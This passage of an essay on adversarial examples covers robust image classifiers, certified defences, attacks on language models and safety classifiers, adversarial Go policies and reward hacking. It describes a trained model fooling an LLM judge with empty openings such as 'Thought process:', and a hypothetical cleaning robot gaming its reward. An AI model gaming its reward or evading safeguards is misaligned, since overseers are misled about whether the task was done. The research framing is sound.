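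Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use AutoAttack as the default test in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They generally exclude defences with random behaviour, optimisation loops or zero gradients, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported record robustness with *MeanSparse*, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 as 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks the same network second, with 73.10%. The lower figure presumably reflects a stronger attack.

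### Guarantees and their price

For a given image, a certified defence proves that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. This proof replaces the search for attacks, but it does not show that the answer is right, so researchers count only certified images that the network classifies correctly.

Randomised smoothing, from Cohen and colleagues' *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has probability p and the runner-up q, the guaranteed straight-line distance is

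R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is about 0.58. More noise could extend the guarantee, but it also makes the image harder to classify. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate carries a small, controlled chance of error.

The certificate's radius of 0.58 would be too small to cover a perturbation like the panda's. Changing each of GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs by one brightness level gives a perturbation with a straight-line length of (1/255) × √150,528, or about 1.5.

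Another approach is to build a network whose output can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. Such networks are much less accurate on clean images. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists certifiable CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies between 71.8% and 78.5%, while an ordinary network reaches about 95%. It tests them at a straight-line distance of 36/255, which is less than one brightness level per number when spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers in an image.

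Attackers can also get around the guarantee with changes that are larger than the certified distance but still invisible to people. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one such attack, which makes the network misclassify the image and issue a certificate for the wrong answer. The proof remains valid, but it relies on straight-line distance, which isn't how people judge similarity.

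### Where image robustness stands

The limits in the main image tests are four to eight times the panda's. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong 2023 model | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best in RobustBench's table (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
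| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Best in RobustBench's table | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The vision transformer, from Wu, Song and colleagues' *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, is not in RobustBench's table. It divides an image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. Much of its gain came from training with five times as many passes over the data, which raised robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%.

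Bunzel matched 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet rows don't show this loss because they compare a large, modern robust network with a small, old ordinary one. Bunzel also notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the benchmark's ranking may understate what is now possible.

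The best CIFAR-10 network in the table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula. For perfect synthetic images it is

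loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E stays the same. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The study's best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

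To see why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled this network, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or created a convincing picture of something else. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer classify them as they would have before the attack. Excluding them raises the estimated human accuracy to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%.

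The match between the predicted plateau and the human score is striking, but I would not lean on it.

The sample was very small, only three members of the research team, the images were made to fool a network rather than people, and the plateau is extrapolated across a billionfold increase in computation. The invalid images are better evidence, because anyone can see from them that a perfect score at 8/255 is the wrong goal.

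Robust accuracy also does not show that a network categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85.0% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because each choice matched only one network in the pair. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust networks that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

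### Language models

Optimised text can make language models comply with requests they were trained to refuse. Bartoldson and colleagues thought it might be impractical to make such large, general-purpose models robust, since researchers had not solved the problem even for image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

Attacks on language models also differ from the panda example in ways that make the image methods hard to carry over. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate units, so a gradient can point in a direction where no actual word lies. There is also no agreed measure of a small change to text. Counting changed words works poorly, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase may change every word but keep the meaning. Without an agreed measure, it is unclear which perturbations the min-max formula should train against or what distance a certificate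 should guarantee. Finally, an image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, whereas a language model can refuse, comply in part or give a useless answer, and someone has to judge which it did.

More reasoning time seems to help models resist some attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used for reasoning before they answered. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, but there were important exceptions.

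In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) attacked models of many sizes on classification tasks, which avoid the difficulty of judging open-ended answers. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but they needed more computation. Attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

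Language-model defences, like earlier image defences, have often failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences with such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority of these defences.

Separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs have done better. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested them against 10,000 synthetic attempts to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased compute by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Synthetic attempts are easier to stop than determined people, and four participants got through all eight stages of a public challenge in February 2025.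 A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduces the added compute by checking all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute.

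## What the example shows about understanding and AI safety

Image classifiers are still less robust than people after a decade of work on defences, and many writers have concluded that the networks lack the understanding people have. They argue that anyone who understands what a panda is would not change their answer because a photograph had been altered too slightly to see. GoogLeNet did change its answer, so on this argument it did not understand what a panda is.

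Goodfellow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of painted fronts that looks real only from the expected angle, and wrote that correct answers on test data do not show that models "truly understand" their tasks. In a starker example from their appendix, they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and for 98% of the noise images it gave some digit a confidence above 50%. This happened partly because the scores had to add up to 100%. But when they changed the output format so that the network could reject all ten digits, it still classified 68% of the noise images as digits.

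"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls criticism of deep networks in particular "somewhat misguided". Simple linear models are also vulnerable to small changes in their input, and a deep network can at least represent a function that resists such changes, although ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, listed defaced stop signs and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle among his reasons for not trusting deep learning systems. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reproduced the panda image and argued that images of this kind count against using deep networks as models of human vision.

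The argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. Even if they are true, robustness is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, which distinguished half-black images from half-white ones, had no adversarial examples, but nobody would say it understood anything.

### Can people be fooled too?

If an adversarial example is defined as an altered image that people judge the same way as the original, no image can be an adversarial example for people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this problem by treating an unhurried person's judgement as correct and testing people who were hurried. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, and calculated perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed each image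 to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

The perturbation could change each pixel's brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is easy to notice. The control was the same perturbation turned upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the perturbation the right way up than with the control. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more often than chance, which is hard to explain by poor image quality alone.

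The effect was small, however. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, apparently the same data, and puts the increase in errors over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points. It also reports a version with no time limit, in which people misidentified cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations covering useful parts of the picture.

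Their main experiments used smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, perturbed towards different classes unrelated to its subject. They might be asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When no pixel changed by more than two brightness levels, people chose the copy perturbed towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. People's answers depended on which class the researchers named, so they were not simply picking the clearer picture.

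In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labelled images. Their first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had confidently labelled as objects such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Given a choice between AlexNet's label and a random one from the set, people picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

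That last figure sounds much stronger than it is. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that someone who matched the machine on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, and that 45% of participants would also have counted if they couldn't see the images. The average person matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered labels that shared their obvious features. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People now agreed with the network only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the network's confidence exceeded 99%. In the earlier test, people had mostly been ruling out labels of the wrong colour or shape.

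None of these studies got people to see a gibbon in the panda, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could. They suggest that the reason may be that the eye cannot register such faint changes, rather than the concepts people apply to what they see. This seems right for the panda, since an ordinary screen cannot even display the perturbation. It would be unfair to credit people with a better concept of a panda for ignoring a change that never reached their eyes.

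But it does not explain the rest of the evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few mistakes when they only had to name the object, even with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, which the eye can detect. An ordinary classifier gets almost everything wrong at half that limit.

Larger perturbations pose the most serious challenge to the first premise. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design the changes and showed people each image for a fifth of a second. At the largest size they tested, people no longer gave the original category for about 90% of the images. When the researchers targeted one of the nine available categories, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost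 no effect on people.

These changes are about twenty times as large, in straight-line distance, as a change of one brightness level throughout the image. They can add visible parts of another animal, so it is debatable whether they fool people or turn the picture into a different one. But random changes of that size don't alter people's answers, and many researchers had assumed that no change of that size would. The first premise therefore still holds for invisible changes, but it is doubtful as a general claim that human categories are stable. People and networks differ greatly in how sensitive they are to small changes, and adversarial training narrows the difference.

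### Patterns beyond human sight

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions what the second premise proves. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that networks pick up non-robust features, which predict labels on new photographs. A network that responds to the perturbation may therefore be responding to something real that people can't see. Similarly, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and we would not say that they misunderstand plumage.

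Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The puzzle is why we should expect the next emerald to be green and not grue. W. V. Quine gave a well-known answer, that evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that were useful to our ancestors. That gives us a reason to trust the patterns we notice, but not to think they are the only ones worth using. In a field such as protein folding, where our ancestors had nothing to gain from good intuitions, a network's patterns could be better than ours.

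Buckner does not draw that conclusion, because a pattern can predict well and still be an artefact. You can work out where the sun was from a lens flare, but the flare is a product of the camera and not an object in the scene. He proposes checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether acting on it changes the thing it is supposed to describe. Transfer between networks is only weak evidence that a pattern passes the first check, because those networks share their training photographs and much of their design.

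Salvatore and colleagues reject the more generous reading. They say it gives up on making machines see as people do, and they argue that it can't explain why robust networks have much smaller perceptual manifolds overall, rather than just ignoring certain features. They also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to people and spread over more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. The same was true of the images it matched to a string of random letters.

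Such images seem to contain no hidden truth about bedrooms, but the two findings are compatible. A pattern may predict the label well in real photographs, while the network also assigns that label to many images that contain the pattern but that nobody would ever photograph. Relying on the pattern is then reasonable for data like the training data, but risky wherever a person or an automated process can choose the input.

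### Does great skill remove the brittleness?

GoogLeNet was a modest system by later standards, so its failure might just reflect limited ability. Go is a good test of this, because programs play it far better than any person and the board has no invisible details.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go badly. It mainly wins by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small living group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

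Repairs have been only partly successful. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three, respectively, mostly with new versions of the ring.

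I think KataGo's failure is better evidence than the panda for the argument about understanding. A beginner knows that surrounded stones die, and a perceptual error cannot explain why KataGo failed to act on that rule. Yet KataGo plainly grasps a great deal about Go that no beginner does, so neither "understands" nor "does not understand" describes it well.

### A robot that fools its own reward

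*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed adversarial examples in the context of accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend. It divided accidents into five research problems and cited the 2013 and 2014 papers under "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It did not cite them under "distributional shift", the problem of inputs that differ from the training data, where one might expect to find the panda.

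Designers often can't write down what they want as a formula. A robot that cleans offices needs a reward for a clean office, and "clean" is an abstract idea that a neural network may have to learn from examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says such a network can be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples". A person searched for the input that made a network misjudge the panda, but the robot can find inputs its reward network misjudges without any hostile intent, because training makes it repeat whatever raises its reward.

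Suppose that a network scores camera images of the office from 0 to 1, and that a properly cleaned office gets 0.9. Images of a dirty office get 0.5 on average, but the score varies by accident with the lighting, the angle and the position of the furniture, with a standard deviation of 0.1. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score the robot can expect without cleaning depends on how many arrangements it tries:

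| Arrangements of a dirty office tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

A robot that tries a hundred arrangements does best by cleaning, but one that tries a million does best by leaving the mess and, for example, tilting a blind so that striped light falls across it. The network is equally accurate in both cases and only the amount of searching differs, so testing the network on ordinary office pictures would not reveal the problem.

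The comparison with the panda is imperfect. FGSM changes each pixel separately, while the robot can produce only images that a real room allows. FGSM also keeps each pixel's change within epsilon, but the robot has no such limit and may rearrange the whole office.

Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one remedy. Here, that would mean finding dirty offices that score well, labelling them "dirty" and training the reward network on them. They added that this could address only some kinds of reward hacking. If a robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing mess, the classifier is right that the image shows none, so there is no error for training to correct. They also proposed combining several rewards, but warned that some bad behaviour might score well on all of them.

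### What happens when a system pushes on a learned reward

Developers now train language models with reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system is optimized too far for such a score. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights took their place. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's judgements, then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

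The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. For this method the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. For n answers, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for ten answers and 3.2 for the 60,000 that the study went up to. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and all the extra selection has been wasted. Larger reward models reached a higher peak before the decline.

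Later work tested combining rewards. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and gave weight to the most pessimistic. This nearly eliminated the decline when the program picked the best of n answers. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't end it, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. The 2016 paper had warned of this problem, which resembles the transfer of adversarial examples between image classifiers.

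*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a case very similar to that of the cleaning robot. Zhao and colleagues were training a language model to solve problems, with a second model judging whether its answers matched the correct ones. The first model ended up writing only short openings, such as "Thought process:", without any solution, and the judge accepted these as correct. Ordinary training had found inputs that fooled the judge, without anyone attacking it. The researchers then trained a new judge on examples of empty openings marked as wrong, which is essentially adversarial training, and it rarely accepted them. This doesn't show how well the new judge would withstand a new search for inputs that fool it, the kind of search that defeated the repaired Go programs.

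### Are invisible changes worth studying?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) objected that the field had settled on an unrealistic problem. They looked for a convincing real case in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and did not find one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and a spammer can rewrite the whole message instead of staying close to a particular starting text. The panda fits the objection well because, as Zhou and Firestone note, a slight rotation or change of size is usually enough to restore the right label in examples of its kind.

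In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agreed that security claims need to assume a realistic attacker, but gave other reasons for the research. One is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone intends to harm it. This has practical importance because of reward hacking: training a system to raise a score also searches for the cases where the score is most wrong.

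That reply justifies looking for worst cases, but not limiting the search to a small epsilon. A small limit is convenient because researchers can assume that the correct label stays the same. Failure within it is also informative, because a network that errs within a tiny distance of a photograph will also err when the search is wider. Success is much less informative, since a reward model could pass every test at 8/255 and still give its highest score to an office with the blinds tilted. Salvatore and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. They expect good behaviour over all possible images and texts to be harder to achieve than correct labels near a photograph.
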